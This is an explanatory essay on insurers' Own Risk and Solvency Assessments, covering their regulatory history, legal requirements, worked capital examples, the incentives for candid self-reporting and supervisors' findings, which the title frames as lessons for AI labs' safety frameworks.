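# What Insurers' Self-Assessed Risk Reports Can Teach About AI Labs' Safety Frameworks

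## What an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment is

Insurers in many countries must write an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), their own forward-looking assessment of the risks they face and the capital they need, and give it to the public authority that supervises them. Companies that build advanced AI now write comparable documents about the dangers of their own models, in some places because the law requires it. In both cases the firm holds most of the information, and outsiders have to work largely from what it chose to examine and write down. Insurers and their supervisors have some twenty years of experience that bears on whether such an assessment improves the way a firm manages risk or becomes a formality that the firm completes and then ignores.

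A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a lab's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models.

### Why insurers hold capital

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, sometimes decades later, so it can only estimate what those claims will cost. It invests the money in the meantime and can lose some of it. Its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed what it expects to owe, is a cushion against both risks. An insurer with assets of 1,000 million that expects to pay out 900 million has capital of 100 million. If a hurricane then adds 120 million to the claims, some policyholders will go unpaid.

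Policyholders can't practically check the size of an insurer's capital cushion, so governments give that job to a supervisor. The supervisor licenses and inspects insurers, enforces a minimum level of capital, and can step in when capital runs short. In the EU, the main capital requirement is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which should be large enough to absorb losses in all but the worst one year in 200. Most insurers calculate it with the standard formula, which EU legislators built around a hypothetical average insurer. Others use their own internal model, which the supervisor must approve.

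No real firm exactly matches the average insurer. The British rules of the 2000s contained a similar formula, and the FCA's *INSPRU 7 Individual Capital Assessment*, a chapter of the UK conduct regulator's rulebook, lists its assumptions: a well-diversified business, good controls, assets that match liabilities, and no large or unusual transactions. A firm that insures only beach houses on one coast is not well diversified, so the formula may understate the capital it needs. Regulators ask a firm's managers to assess its risks mainly because the managers are best placed to know where the formula doesn't fit.

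### Where the idea came from

The UK was early to require insurers to assess their own capital needs. The consultancy Watson Wyatt dates the proposal to July 2003, the final rules to June 2004 and the start of the regime to 1 January 2005. Each insurer wrote an individual capital assessment, estimating how much capital would keep its probability of failure over the next year to 0.5%. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, reviewed the estimate and sent its own figure in a letter to the firm's board. Under the rules that the FCA later inherited, an insurer could reject the figure and argue its case. If the argument failed, the regulator could force the firm to hold the capital by changing the terms of its licence. According to Mondaq's *Insurance Market Update December 2005 Regulation* (2005), the FSA also wanted firms to build the calculations into their own risk management,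 which it called the "Use Test".

The first results were mixed. In October 2005, the FSA said that British insurers were underestimating the capital they needed, and that some relied too heavily on emergency measures that managers would take once trouble had started (Canadian Underwriter, 2005). By the end of the first full round of reviews, the gap had narrowed. General insurers (those selling home, motor and similar cover) put their needs at £14 billion and the regulator added £1.8 billion, or about 13%, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Industry ICA reviews impress regulator*. The trade article *UK insurers well prepared for Solvency II* gives the regulator's average figure as 114% of the firm's own, with most firms between 100% and 110%. Because the average is above that range, it implies that a minority of firms had estimates that were much too low. The Association of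 British Insurers polled 24 general insurers and concluded that the regime had helped to embed a risk-based approach to capital, though firms wanted better dialogue with the FSA (Insurance Journal, 2006).

The ORSA is only partly a product of the 2008 financial crisis, though people often describe it as one. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for insurance supervision, had already included a chapter on the ORSA in its *Guidance paper on enterprise risk management for capital adequacy and solvency purposes* (2007). EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, later recounted that European supervisors circulated a first draft of their requirements in May 2008, which was four months before Lehman Brothers collapsed.

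The crisis led the United States to adopt an ORSA requirement and turned attention to whole corporate groups. *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, a background page from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), traces that requirement to American International Group (AIG). AIG's worst trouble came from AIG Financial Products, a London unit that was not an insurer but whose losses threatened the insurance companies in the same group. A capital formula for each insurance company gives little warning of danger elsewhere in the group, so state regulators wanted a view of the whole group. The NAIC introduced the American ORSA in November 2011 and adopted a model act, a template that states can pass as their own law, on 12 September 2012. Another motive was equivalence with EU regulation, which the NAIC believed the act would help bring about, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC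 Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012).

### What the law requires, and of whom

In the EU the legal basis is Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive, a regime that LexisNexis' *EU Solvency II* dates to 1 January 2016. The article's text, available as EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, requires at least three assessments from every insurer and reinsurer under the directive:

- The insurer's overall solvency needs, given its specific risks, the limits its leaders have approved for risk-taking, and its business strategy.
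- Whether the insurer complies continuously, and not merely on reporting dates, with the capital requirements and with the rules on the money it sets aside for future claims.
- How far the insurer's actual risks depart from the assumptions behind its SCR.

Article 45(4) requires the insurer to take the assessment into account in its strategic decisions. Article 45(7) provides that the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". This departs from the British regime, where the regulator used the firm's estimate as the starting point for its own figure. An EU insurer does not raise its legal minimum by reporting that it needs more capital than the SCR. The supervisor can impose a capital add-on, but only through a separate procedure.

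American law covers fewer firms. The NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012) exempts an insurer that writes less than $500 million of premium a year if its group writes less than $1 billion. A small insurer inside a large group appears in the group's report. A state insurance commissioner can waive the requirement for a large insurer in unusual circumstances, and can impose it on a small one, for instance when the insurer is in hazardous financial condition. Insurers filed the first reports in 2015, and the NAIC now estimates about 300 reports a year, some 200 from groups and 100 from single companies.

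The international reference point is Insurance Core Principle 16, the IAIS standard on risk management, whose 2011 edition is dated 1 October 2011 (IAIS, *Enterprise Risk Management for Solvency Purposes*, 2011). In the IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024), 64% of 67 supervisory authorities fully observed the standard that requires an ORSA, and 28% did not observe it. The review relied on the authorities' own answers, supplemented by a desk review, and only 42% of eligible members took part. Those that did not take part seem likely to be further behind, in which case the true share without a requirement is higher.

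The European rules are about to change. Insurers must currently carry out an ORSA "regularly". The amending directive, on EUR-Lex, requires one every year, but allows small and non-complex insurers and certain captives (insurers that a company owns to cover its own risks) to do one every two years. It also adds analysis of the wider economy and, for insurers with material exposure to climate risk, at least two long-term climate scenarios. EIOPA has proposed deleting about 83 of 294 guidelines, including ORSA guidelines, because the new framework makes them redundant or firms already follow them. The changes take effect on 30 January 2027, according to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026).

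### The cycle, step by step

The ORSA is the part of enterprise risk management (ERM) that connects a firm's risks to its capital and plans. ERM means managing all of a firm's risks together and reporting on them to senior managers and the board. Supervisors largely let insurers choose the method for the ORSA. EIOPA wrote in its draft guidelines that the insurer should decide how to carry out the assessment, given the nature, scale and complexity of its risks.

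The assessment starts from the business plan, because the plan determines which risks the insurer will take on. An insurer that intends to double its flood business has to assess the risks it will face after doing so. Article 262 of the EU's detailed rules, in EIOPA's *Overall solvency needs*, therefore covers risks that the insurer "is or could be exposed to". The assessment usually looks three to five years ahead, while the SCR covers one year. The IAIS found that one western European supervisor asks for 10 to 15 years from insurers that sell long-term guarantees.

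The insurer next lists its material risks. The current text of Core Principle 16, in the IAIS's *ICP and ComFrame Online Tool*, names a minimum set: insurance risk (claims may cost more than expected), credit risk (a debtor may default), market risk (investments may lose value), concentration risk (too much exposure in one place), operational risk (staff or systems may fail), and liquidity risk (the insurer may be unable to sell assets in time to pay its bills). An insurer that belongs to a group also includes risks that arise elsewhere in the group, a lesson from AIG. The insurer should also state which risks it can and cannot quantify.

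The insurer then estimates how much capital it needs for these risks. It makes many choices here, and the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025), a draft revision of the American instructions, asks it to describe them: what counts as solvent, over what period, with which risks in the model, and at what probability of survival. The method of adding risks together deserves special attention. Suppose that an insurer needs 80 million against market losses and 60 million against heavy claims. If it assumes that both always strike together, it needs the sum, 140 million. If it assumes that the two are unrelated, a common formula gives

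√(80² + 60²) = 100 million.

With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the same formula gives

√(80² + 60² + 2 × 0.5 × 80 × 60) ≈ 122 million.

So one assumption can cut the stated need by more than a quarter. The NAIC calls the relationships between risk categories one of the hardest things to model. The IAIS wants insurance groups to be able to show how much of the saving from diversification would remain in a crisis.

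In the EU, the insurer then compares its own estimate with the SCR and explains the difference. The two figures can reasonably differ, because the SCR describes an average firm over one year and the ORSA describes this firm over the life of its plan. An unexplained gap is more worrying, and so, arguably, is an own estimate that always exactly matches the SCR.

The assessment also includes stress tests, which calculate what a chosen bad event, such as a pandemic or a sharp fall in interest rates, would do to the firm. American regulators do not prescribe a standard set of events because they consider every insurer's risks to be different, though a commissioner may suggest how severe the tests should be. The IAIS also allows supervisors to set common tests, which make insurers easier to compare. In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from the firm's failure, for example the point at which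 its business becomes unviable or the market loses confidence in it, and works back to the events that could cause it. Because the outcome is always failure, the analyst cannot make the test mild by choosing a mild event, as is possible in an ordinary stress test, but the firm must still judge how likely the resulting events are.

Core Principle 16 makes the board and senior management responsible for the ORSA and recommends, where appropriate, an independent review by an experienced person. When EIOPA published its final report on the guidelines in 2012, Insurance Journal (2012) listed among the main points that boards should take an active part in the assessment, including by steering how staff perform it and challenging what they find. For example, a board might ask why the worst storm in the model is milder than one the company experienced ten years ago. EIOPA tied this role to the board's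 duty not to take on more risk than the capital base allows.

Staff then write the ORSA report for the supervisor. The European version, under Article 306 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), presents the results and the insurer's conclusions, the methods and main assumptions, a comparison of the insurer's needs with its legal requirement and its actual capital, and an account of risks that the SCR leaves out. The American version, the ORSA Summary Report, has three sections:

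- Section 1 describes the insurer's risk management framework, including who answers for which risks and how much risk the insurer is willing to accept.
- Section 2 assesses each material risk, in normal conditions and under stress.
- Section 3 compares the capital of the whole group with its needs, now and over the business plan. An insurer that expects to fall short must describe what it has done or will do about it.

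The chief risk officer or an equivalent executive signs the American report, which is confidential by law. Under the NAIC's model act, the officer attests, to the best of their knowledge, that the insurer applies the process in the report and that the board or its committee has received a copy. The officer does not attest that the numbers are correct or that anyone has read the copy. Under a revision due in December 2026, the report must also summarize how much each main category of risk contributes to the total capital need, because, the NAIC explains, a single ratio can hide which risks drive that need.

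Finally, supervisors use the reports to decide which insurers to watch more closely, according to the IAIS, and one authority checks whether the results feed back into the insurer's strategy. American examiners may look less deeply at an insurer whose risk management suits its risks, which gives firms a practical reason to do the work well. Under Core Principle 16, a supervisor can demand further calculations, stronger risk management or, where appropriate, more capital. The IAIS warns against routinely requiring extra capital, since that would undermine the standard requirements. The model act's only penalty is a daily fine for filing late, so a commissioner who receives a shallow report on time has to rely on persuasion, examination and powers from other laws.

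The insurer repeats all this at least once a year in most regimes, and sooner if its risks change significantly.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer has 180 million in capital and an SCR of 120 million, so its solvency ratio is 180 ÷ 120, or 150%. Over the next three years, it plans to sell more home insurance along one stretch of coast. Its risk staff doubt that the standard formula fits such a business, and they estimate that the insurer needs 140 million in capital. The law still requires only 120 million, but the insurer has to show the difference in its report.

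The staff then test a bad year in which a severe storm and a fall in bond prices together cost 70 million. Capital drops to 110 million and the ratio to 110 ÷ 120, or about 92%. The insurer would be in breach of its SCR, so the board must act before the storm. It could buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) that would pay 20 million of the loss. It could raise 15 million of new capital, or save the same amount by cutting the dividend. It could also slow its growth on the coast, which would reduce the SCR. The table shows the arithmetic in millions. It leaves out the price of the reinsurance and keeps the SCR at 120 throughout, although a real shock would usually change it.

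| Situation | Capital | SCR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 180 | 120 | 150% |
| After the stress | 110 | 120 | 92% |
| After the stress, with reinsurance that pays 20 | 130 | 120 | 108% |
| After the stress, with 15 of new capital | 125 | 120 | 104% |
| After a loss of exactly 60 | 120 | 120 | 100% |

For the reverse stress test, the staff start with the failure, a breach of the SCR, and work backwards to find what could cause it. The insurer has 180 million and must keep 120 million, so any loss above 60 million causes a breach. A storm costing 40 million or a market fall costing 25 million would not be enough alone, but both in the same year would cost 65 million. The board learns from this that two fairly ordinary misfortunes can cause a breach, even if it had regarded the original 70 million scenario as far-fetched.

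The outcome depends heavily on the insurer's own choice of stress scenario. If the staff had picked a storm and a market fall that together cost 55 million, the ratio after stress would have been 104%, the report would have shown no breach, and the board would have had no obvious reason to change its plans.

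## Why a self-written assessment could help or become a formality

In the worked example above, the coastal insurer's board learned something useful because its staff chose a severe enough storm. No law specified which storm to use. Scholars of regulation disagree about how well firms use that kind of freedom, and their debate has mostly been about other industries.

### Why regulators might require planning

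Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A regulator can prescribe a method, such as the type of filter a factory must fit to its chimney. It can limit the result, such as the amount of soot that leaves the chimney, and let the factory decide how to comply. Or it can require the factory to plan by identifying its hazards, writing down how it will control them, and checking that the controls work. Coglianese and Lazer call this last approach management-based regulation. The ORSA is an example, though insurers also face a conventional capital rule.

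Planning rules are most useful where the alternatives work badly. Regulators get little use from limits on results they can't measure in time, or from a prescribed method when firms differ too much for one method to suit them all. Insurance has both problems, because supervisors want to know whether an insurer will be able to pay its claims many years from now, and no formula describes every insurer well.

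The main argument for planning rules is that managers know more about their firm's risks than the state does. Staff may also be more willing to follow rules that their own company wrote. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the law still has to make firms plan because looking for problems costs money. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a review of its operations will uncover a saving of $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing. The review is worth $100,000 to the firm, so the firm will skip it if it costs $150,000, even if the public would also have gained from the findings. A legal duty to plan takes away that choice. Once the firm has paid for the review, it has its own reason to act on any saving it finds.

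The argument is weaker where the firm's interests and the public's diverge. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the review will uncover a problem that only the public would gain from fixing, and that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected value of the review falls to

0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000,

and the firm would rather not know. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most commonly lack sufficient reason either to plan properly or to carry out the plan. In that case the regulator has to check both, because a firm left alone will write the plan that costs it least.

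Insurers are somewhere in between. The owners of a failed insurer lose their capital, so they have good reason to learn about serious risks. But they can't lose more than their capital. In the earlier hurricane example, they lost 100 million and policyholders bore the other 20 million. Knowing more about a risk also doesn't oblige anyone to reduce it, and a statistical study discussed later suggests better risk information may even increase misconduct.

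### Evidence from polluters and food processors

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Under the Massachusetts law, a plant had to analyze how it used chemicals, write a reduction plan, and have a state-authorized planner certify it, but it did not have to carry the plan out. In one survey, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

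*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used these state laws as a natural experiment. It compared changes at manufacturing plants that were subject to a planning law with changes at plants that were not, covering just over 31,000 plants in all. Toxic releases fell further at the plants with a planning duty, and those plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it needed less of a chemical. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), the project's report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, calls the effect measurable but does not give its size. *The impact of pollution prevention* (2015) found that the average individual project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year. This figure does not measure the effect of the laws, since a law might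 prompt a plant to start several such projects or none.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the improvement Bennear measured. First, states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Second, some of the improvement may have been in reporting rather than in pollution. Plants reported their own releases, and had to do so only if they used more than a threshold amount of a chemical, so a plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the data even though it still pollutes. Another paper from the same project, which Stavins and Miller summarize, estimates that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which studies the same kind of planning law, adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending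 on whether regulators can verify the reports.

Food safety is a rougher test. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry processors have had to identify the points at which their products could become contaminated and set a limit for each. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, including incomplete hazard analyses at 42. Yet the department also found that Salmonella had become 10% to 60% less common than before the rules, depending on the product. Even incomplete plans may have helped, but the department had introduced Salmonella limits and testing alongside the planning rules, and these may explain much of the decline. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the before-and-after figures do not control for other causes.

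Coglianese and Nash conclude from four empirical studies, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, that such strategies can improve a firm's performance, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend on them. By that standard, insurance regulation uses the ORSA sensibly, because it supplements a capital requirement rather than replacing it.

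### How an assessment becomes a display

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics and the best-known critic of formal risk management, argues in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that firms built enterprise risk management around evidence an auditor could check. He calls this the "logic of the audit trail", and says the security it gave firms was limited at best and illusory at worst. *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (Eight to Late, 2012), a review, includes Power's explanation of why firms like to work this way. Compliance keeps staff busy, but it is also a "cognitively comfortable world" in which they can see that they have followed the rules. Imagining what else might go wrong is uncomfortable, and nobody can say when they have done enough of it.

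In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes a similar process in employment law. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies and setting up grievance procedures and special offices. Edelman called these symbolic structures, because an employer could have all of them without changing whom it hired or promoted. Judges then began to accept the structures as evidence of compliance. An insurance supervisor could make the same mistake, because it is much harder to judge whether an insurer understands its risks than to check whether its report has all the required sections.

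A self-written assessment can become a formality when staff write it for its official reader. A risk officer knows that the supervisor will see the report, and that investigators may read it if the insurer fails. "We have too much flood business on one river and have not decided what to do about it" would help the board but look terrible in an inquiry. "Management monitors flood exposure against approved limits" is much safer to write, but gives the board nothing to act on. Power notes in a later essay, *Artefacts of risk management* (Risk&Regulation, 2016), that many studies find people protecting themselves with "defendable audit trails", which may increase the overall risk.

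Firms can also copy their risk categories from official guidance. The IAIS's minimum list, which runs from insurance risk to liquidity risk, applies to every insurer, so a firm can write a paragraph under each heading without thinking hard about its own business. Dangers that don't fit the headings are easy to miss. Power points out that before 2008 the usual measures of financial soundness covered each bank separately and poorly represented the known danger that banks could bring one another down. Regulators cannot easily prevent copying. Coglianese and Lazer explain that inspectors struggle to enforce vague instructions consistently, while detailed ones remove the flexibility that made planning attractive, and firms may treat even optional guidance as binding.

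Finally, the board may approve the report without challenging it. Directors often receive a finished document from managers who know far more than they do, and objecting may delay the filing. American law puts little pressure on directors, since the only thing the risk officer must attest about the board is that it or its committee received a copy. Power criticizes the concept of "risk appetite", the amount of risk that a firm is willing to take. Sales staff and auditors in the same company usually want very different amounts, and Power would have them argue it out because a firm learns its real limits through the argument. A board that approves a single figure from the risk department may never hear the disagreement.

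Power thinks risk documents can be useful, and he accepts the surgeon Atul Gawande's case that well-designed checklists save lives in cockpits and operating rooms. But the pilot who reads the checklist is about to fly the plane, while an ORSA report can be far removed from the underwriter deciding whether to insure one more beach house. Power also thinks researchers should establish case by case how strong the audit logic is. His argument and Edelman's explain how an assessment could become a display, but they don't show how often the ORSA has become one.

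### The cost of candour

A self-assessment is useful only if the firm is willing to report weaknesses it would rather not disclose. Suppose an insurer discovers a weakness in its business. Admitting it would cost 10 million in extra capital, repairs and closer supervision. Hiding it would cost nothing unless the supervisor found out, and then 40 million. If the chance of detection is p, hiding costs 40 × p million on average. An insurer that cares only about cost will therefore hide the weakness if 40 × p is less than 10, which is when p is below 25%. If admitting the weakness cost only 2 million, the threshold would drop to 5%.

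| Cost of admitting (millions) | Cost if caught hiding (millions) | The insurer hides if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 2 | 40 | 5% |
| 10 | 200 | 5% |

Multiplying the penalty for hiding a weakness by five has the same effect on the threshold as dividing what a firm loses by admitting it by five. But a supervisor may struggle to prove that a firm knowingly hid a weakness, and a harsh penalty for hiding problems gives managers a reason not to look for them. Catching more of what firms hide may also be hard, because a firm's knowledge is most valuable for hazards that outsiders can't see, and, as Coglianese and Lazer observe, those may be the hazards it can most easily hide. Reducing what firms lose by admitting weaknesses is therefore an attractive option.

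Real managers have other motives too. Some are honest out of professional pride, and an insurer that admits a weakness may fix it before it causes a loss. But the person who has to report the weakness may have caused it, and the company's calculation doesn't include the damage to that person's career.

### Two legal protections

European and American law each lower the cost of admission, in different ways.

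The European protection is Article 45, under which the ORSA does not set the capital requirement. The coastal insurer can report that it needs 140 million and still be required to hold only 120 million. Under the old British regime, which started from the firm's own figure, the same honest estimate could have raised its requirement by 20 million. British insurers did underestimate their needs in the early days of that regime, which is consistent with the incentive to report a lower figure, although inexperience could also explain it.

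This protection is incomplete because supervisors can still impose a capital add-on through a separate procedure. One ground for an add-on is that the insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind the standard formula, and Article 45 requires the insurer to assess that difference. A careful manager may therefore worry that a frank assessment will lead supervisors to start that procedure, even though the report can't raise the capital requirement by itself.

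In the United States, the NAIC's model act protects the report from outsiders by making the commissioner's copy confidential and privileged. The public can't obtain it through open-records laws, and people who sue the insurer can't subpoena it or use it as evidence. The commissioner can't testify about it in a private lawsuit either. Other regulators may see it only if they agree in writing to keep it confidential, and the commissioner needs the insurer's written consent to show it to an outside consultant. New Hampshire's ORSA statute, for example, contains the main confidentiality rule. According to Foley & Lardner, insurance trade groups had a say in drafting the act, and the NAIC believed it should satisfy insurers' concerns about confidentiality.

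The act still lets the commissioner use the report against the insurer in any regulatory or legal action that is part of the office's duties. Its protections also focus on copies held by the insurance department, the NAIC and its consultants, and are less explicit about whether a court could order an insurer to produce its own copy.

### What secrecy gives up

One objection is that a secret report puts no public pressure on the firm. Coglianese and Lazer make this point about Massachusetts, which treated pollution plans as proprietary, so neighbours of a plant could not use its plan to demand improvements. Similarly, customers and investors can't compare insurers' reports, and academics can't check whether last year's scenarios were realistic.

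Because the reports are secret, their usefulness also depends almost entirely on how well the supervisor can judge them. In food regulation, for example, government inspectors were present at every American meat plant, but they could assess only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Two of the largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Inspectors visited fish processors about once a year, and on roughly half the visits the production line they had picked wasn't running, so they reviewed the paperwork instead.

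But publishing a report can also make it more expensive to admit a weakness, because competitors and plaintiffs can use the admission. Suppose the cost of admitting it rises from 2 million to 12 million, and the cost of being caught hiding it is 40 million. The chance of detection above which admitting is cheaper than hiding then rises from 5% to 30%. An insurer with a 10% chance of being caught would admit the weakness in a confidential report but hide it in a public one, unless outside readers could raise that chance above 30%. They might do so where they can check the facts themselves, but an insurer's internal weaknesses are hard to see from outside. The same trade-off applies to AI labs' reports.

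Independent auditors are a possible compromise, since they could examine the assessment in detail without publishing it. But if the firm chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

### How to recognize real use

Four observable signs help distinguish an assessment that a firm uses from one it writes only to meet a requirement. Because the reports are largely confidential, outsiders usually have to learn from supervisors or the firms whether these signs are present.

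- The assessment changed a decision. The insurer bought reinsurance, for example, or slowed its growth on the coast. The dates matter, because a firm can easily credit its assessment with a decision it had already made.
- The report names risks specific to the firm. A quick test is to replace the insurer's name with a competitor's. If the text still seems accurate, the insurer probably copied its categories.
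- The report includes unfavourable findings, ideally ones that the supervisor could not easily have discovered. A report without any may come from a sound insurer, but it looks much worse if the insurer later suffers a large loss from a risk that its managers knew about and left out.
- At least one scenario is severe enough to threaten the firm. The coastal insurer's 70 million loss meets this test. If an insurer comfortably survives every scenario year after year, the supervisor should ask who chose the scenarios and which ones they rejected.

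## What supervisors found when they reviewed the reports

Supervisors can read insurers' confidential reports, and several have published general findings without naming firms. EIOPA (2017), published in June of that year, covers the most countries. It combines what 31 national authorities, from every EU member state plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, had observed up to the end of 2016, the first year in which the Solvency II rules applied.

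The vast majority of insurers had working internal processes and involved the managers responsible for risk, actuarial work and similar functions, although small insurers had more trouble with written policies and data. But boards did not seem fully involved, and so left crucial parts of the assessment unchallenged. Most board members' strategic decisions did not reflect the assessment's results. Firms also relied too heavily on the standard formula, and their stress tests needed to improve.

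EIOPA gave no figures for terms such as "majority" and "many", and it relied on what the national authorities reported. Insurers were also new to the regime, so some of the faults may have come from inexperience. But supervisors elsewhere, using other methods, found much the same combination of sound procedures and thin content.

### What unanimous answers can show

Insurers on the Isle of Man, a British Crown dependency with its own supervisor, gave a more flattering account of themselves. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) covers non-life insurers that the authority classes as low-impact. Between September 2023 and February 2024, 93 of them answered a questionnaire. The authority then asked ten for further information and carried out a desk-based review of it. It chose the ten by risk and spread them across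 the companies that manage insurers on the island.

All 93 said that their boards had steered the assessment and challenged the results, but fewer agreed as the questions became more specific.

| What insurers told the authority | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| The board steered the assessment and challenged the results | 100% |
| The report included forward-looking stress tests | 98% |
| The report assessed whether the firm's risk management was adequate | 72% |
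| The report included a reverse stress test | 71% |
| The firm considered capital needs beyond the legal minimum | 52% |
| The report assessed material risks that the firm could not quantify | 49% |

A reverse stress test either exists or doesn't. Whether a board "challenged" something is a matter of judgement, and a director who asked one question at one meeting can honestly answer yes. Almost any board will therefore give that answer, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that a supervisor believes, before asking, that 60% of boards really challenge their reports. Suppose too that all of those boards say yes, and that 95% of the others also say yes. The probability that a board which says yes really challenges its report is then

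0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.61.

The supervisor has moved from 60% to 61%.

Admissions are more informative, because a firm has little to gain from falsely admitting an omission. The 29% of firms that said they ran no reverse stress test almost certainly didn't run one, and the true share could be higher. It is harder to interpret the answer from the 48% that said they had not considered capital beyond the minimum. In the same questionnaire, 99% of firms said their report linked their risks and risk appetite to their overall capital needs, so at least 47% must have given both answers. Some may have concluded that they needed nothing extra. Others may have taken the legal minimum as their need, although the authority told insurers not to substitute the SCR for their own assessment.

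No insurer reported that its risks deviated materially from the assumptions behind the capital formula, but fewer than half of the 93 insurers could have made the comparison. The rules exempt one category of licence, class 12, and every class 12 insurer answered "not applicable". These include all the insurers that forecast only one year ahead, which were 53% of the total. It is still surprising that none of the others reported a material deviation, because EIOPA, writing about the EU formula, expects every insurer to deviate from it at least slightly. A small, simple insurer might deviate only slightly, but it is less plausible that every insurer that made the comparison did.

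The published findings cover the questionnaire answers but not how often the ten firms' documents agreed with them. In its press statement, the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority (2024) concluded that most insurers "appear to have put in place the appropriate frameworks". The evidence supports that cautious wording but doesn't establish that the frameworks affect decisions.

Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, compared insurers' answers with ORSA reports. Its *Insurance Undertakings' Own Risk and Solvency Assessments* (2019) draws on a questionnaire sent to 31 life and non-life insurers of different sizes, visits to three of them, and officials' reading of insurers' ORSA reports. All 31 said they had assessed their capital needs on the basis of their own risks, risk tolerance and strategy, but the reports suggested that many had not. Most of the assessments that officials read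 started from the SCR calculation.

Different readings of the question may explain some of this gap. An insurer that starts with the standard formula and adjusts it could sincerely call the result its own, and Finansinspektionen lists modifying the formula's assumptions as an acceptable method. The supervisor also did not publish how many reports failed the test. Even so, the comparison is the best available check on how insurers describe their own assessments, and their answers were clearly more favorable than their documents justified.

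### Capital figures taken from the formula

The Swedish answers also show how far insurers moved away from the formula. Seven of the 31 said their own estimate of their needs exactly matched the SCR under the standard formula. Eighteen said they used some methods or assumptions of their own, such as for operational risk, but only two used a different time period or calibration. Nine had defined what would count as a significant difference between their risks and the formula's assumptions, and only two of those had expressed it as a number.

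Swedish officials found that several reports stated the capital need as a fixed percentage of the SCR, such as 120%, usually without explaining where the percentage came from. They took the percentage to show how much risk the firm would tolerate, rather than how much risk it had. The coastal insurer from the earlier example has an SCR of 120 million, so a need of 120% would be 144 million, which happens to be close to the 140 million its staff worked out from its actual business. But an insurer with the same SCR and no houses on the coast would also arrive at 144 million, so the board would learn nothing about the coastal risk from that figure.

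Hong Kong's insurers had similar trouble. The Insurance Authority's *Key Observations from the First ORSA Reports* covers 120 reports, the first that insurers there prepared under a guideline in force since 1 January 2020. Several insurers set their capital targets at an arbitrary margin above the legal requirement. Some declared "No appetite for breaches" of that requirement but set targets only slightly above it, so a modest loss would wipe out the margin. On the Isle of Man, many insurers had set a target of 150% of the solvency capital requirement, and the island's regulator asked each to document why its target suited its business.

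Copying the formula takes little work, and a small insurer may have nobody who can build an alternative. EIOPA accepts simpler methods for such firms, such as doing their own calculation for only their most important risks. Insurers may also copy the formula for a less innocent reason, which is that they fear a capital add-on. Finansinspektionen found that insurers often argued, briefly and with little support, that the formula suited them, instead of describing where it did not.

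Supervisors seem aware of the worry. The Swedish authority wrote that identifying differences would not necessarily lead it to take further action. EIOPA anticipated that firms might fear having to develop an internal model if they reported major deviations, and replied that the purpose of the ORSA was to improve risk management. Neither statement rules out a tougher response. The reviews can't show whether firms copied because of this worry or because they lacked time or skill.

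### Boards and decisions

EIOPA concluded that the use of ORSA results in decisions did not meet the directive's requirements, a serious finding despite the mild language.

Supervisors usually have to look for a board's involvement in its minutes. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and insurance supervisor, did so in 2017. According to *Singapore insurers called to “refine” risk assessment reports* (Taruc, 2017), the minutes often left it unclear whether directors had actively discussed the report with managers. The discussions they did record were mostly about capital adequacy, stress test results, and compliance with the rule requiring the ORSA. Directors generally did not discuss emerging risks, the link with business strategy, the key assumptions, or whether the stress scenarios were plausible. A board that discusses the result of a storm test but not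 the choice of storm can't catch the error that mattered most in the coastal example.

Swedish officials had the same difficulty with minutes and reports. They wanted boards to choose the stress tests and question the underlying risk analysis, not just approve a policy and a finished document. They also recommended recording the board's involvement in the minutes. That would help supervisors, but a company secretary who knows they will read the minutes can exaggerate how much the board discussed. Short minutes can also leave out a good debate.

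Outsourcing an ORSA can distance it from the people who should use it. Eleven of the 31 Swedish insurers had outsourced some or all of their ORSA work, in some cases to another company in the same group. In Hong Kong, some general insurers attached an outside actuarial consultant's statement on matters such as the right level of capital, and the supervisor reminded them that this decision belonged to the board. Outside help may improve the calculations, especially at a small firm, but it becomes a problem when nobody inside the firm can explain them.

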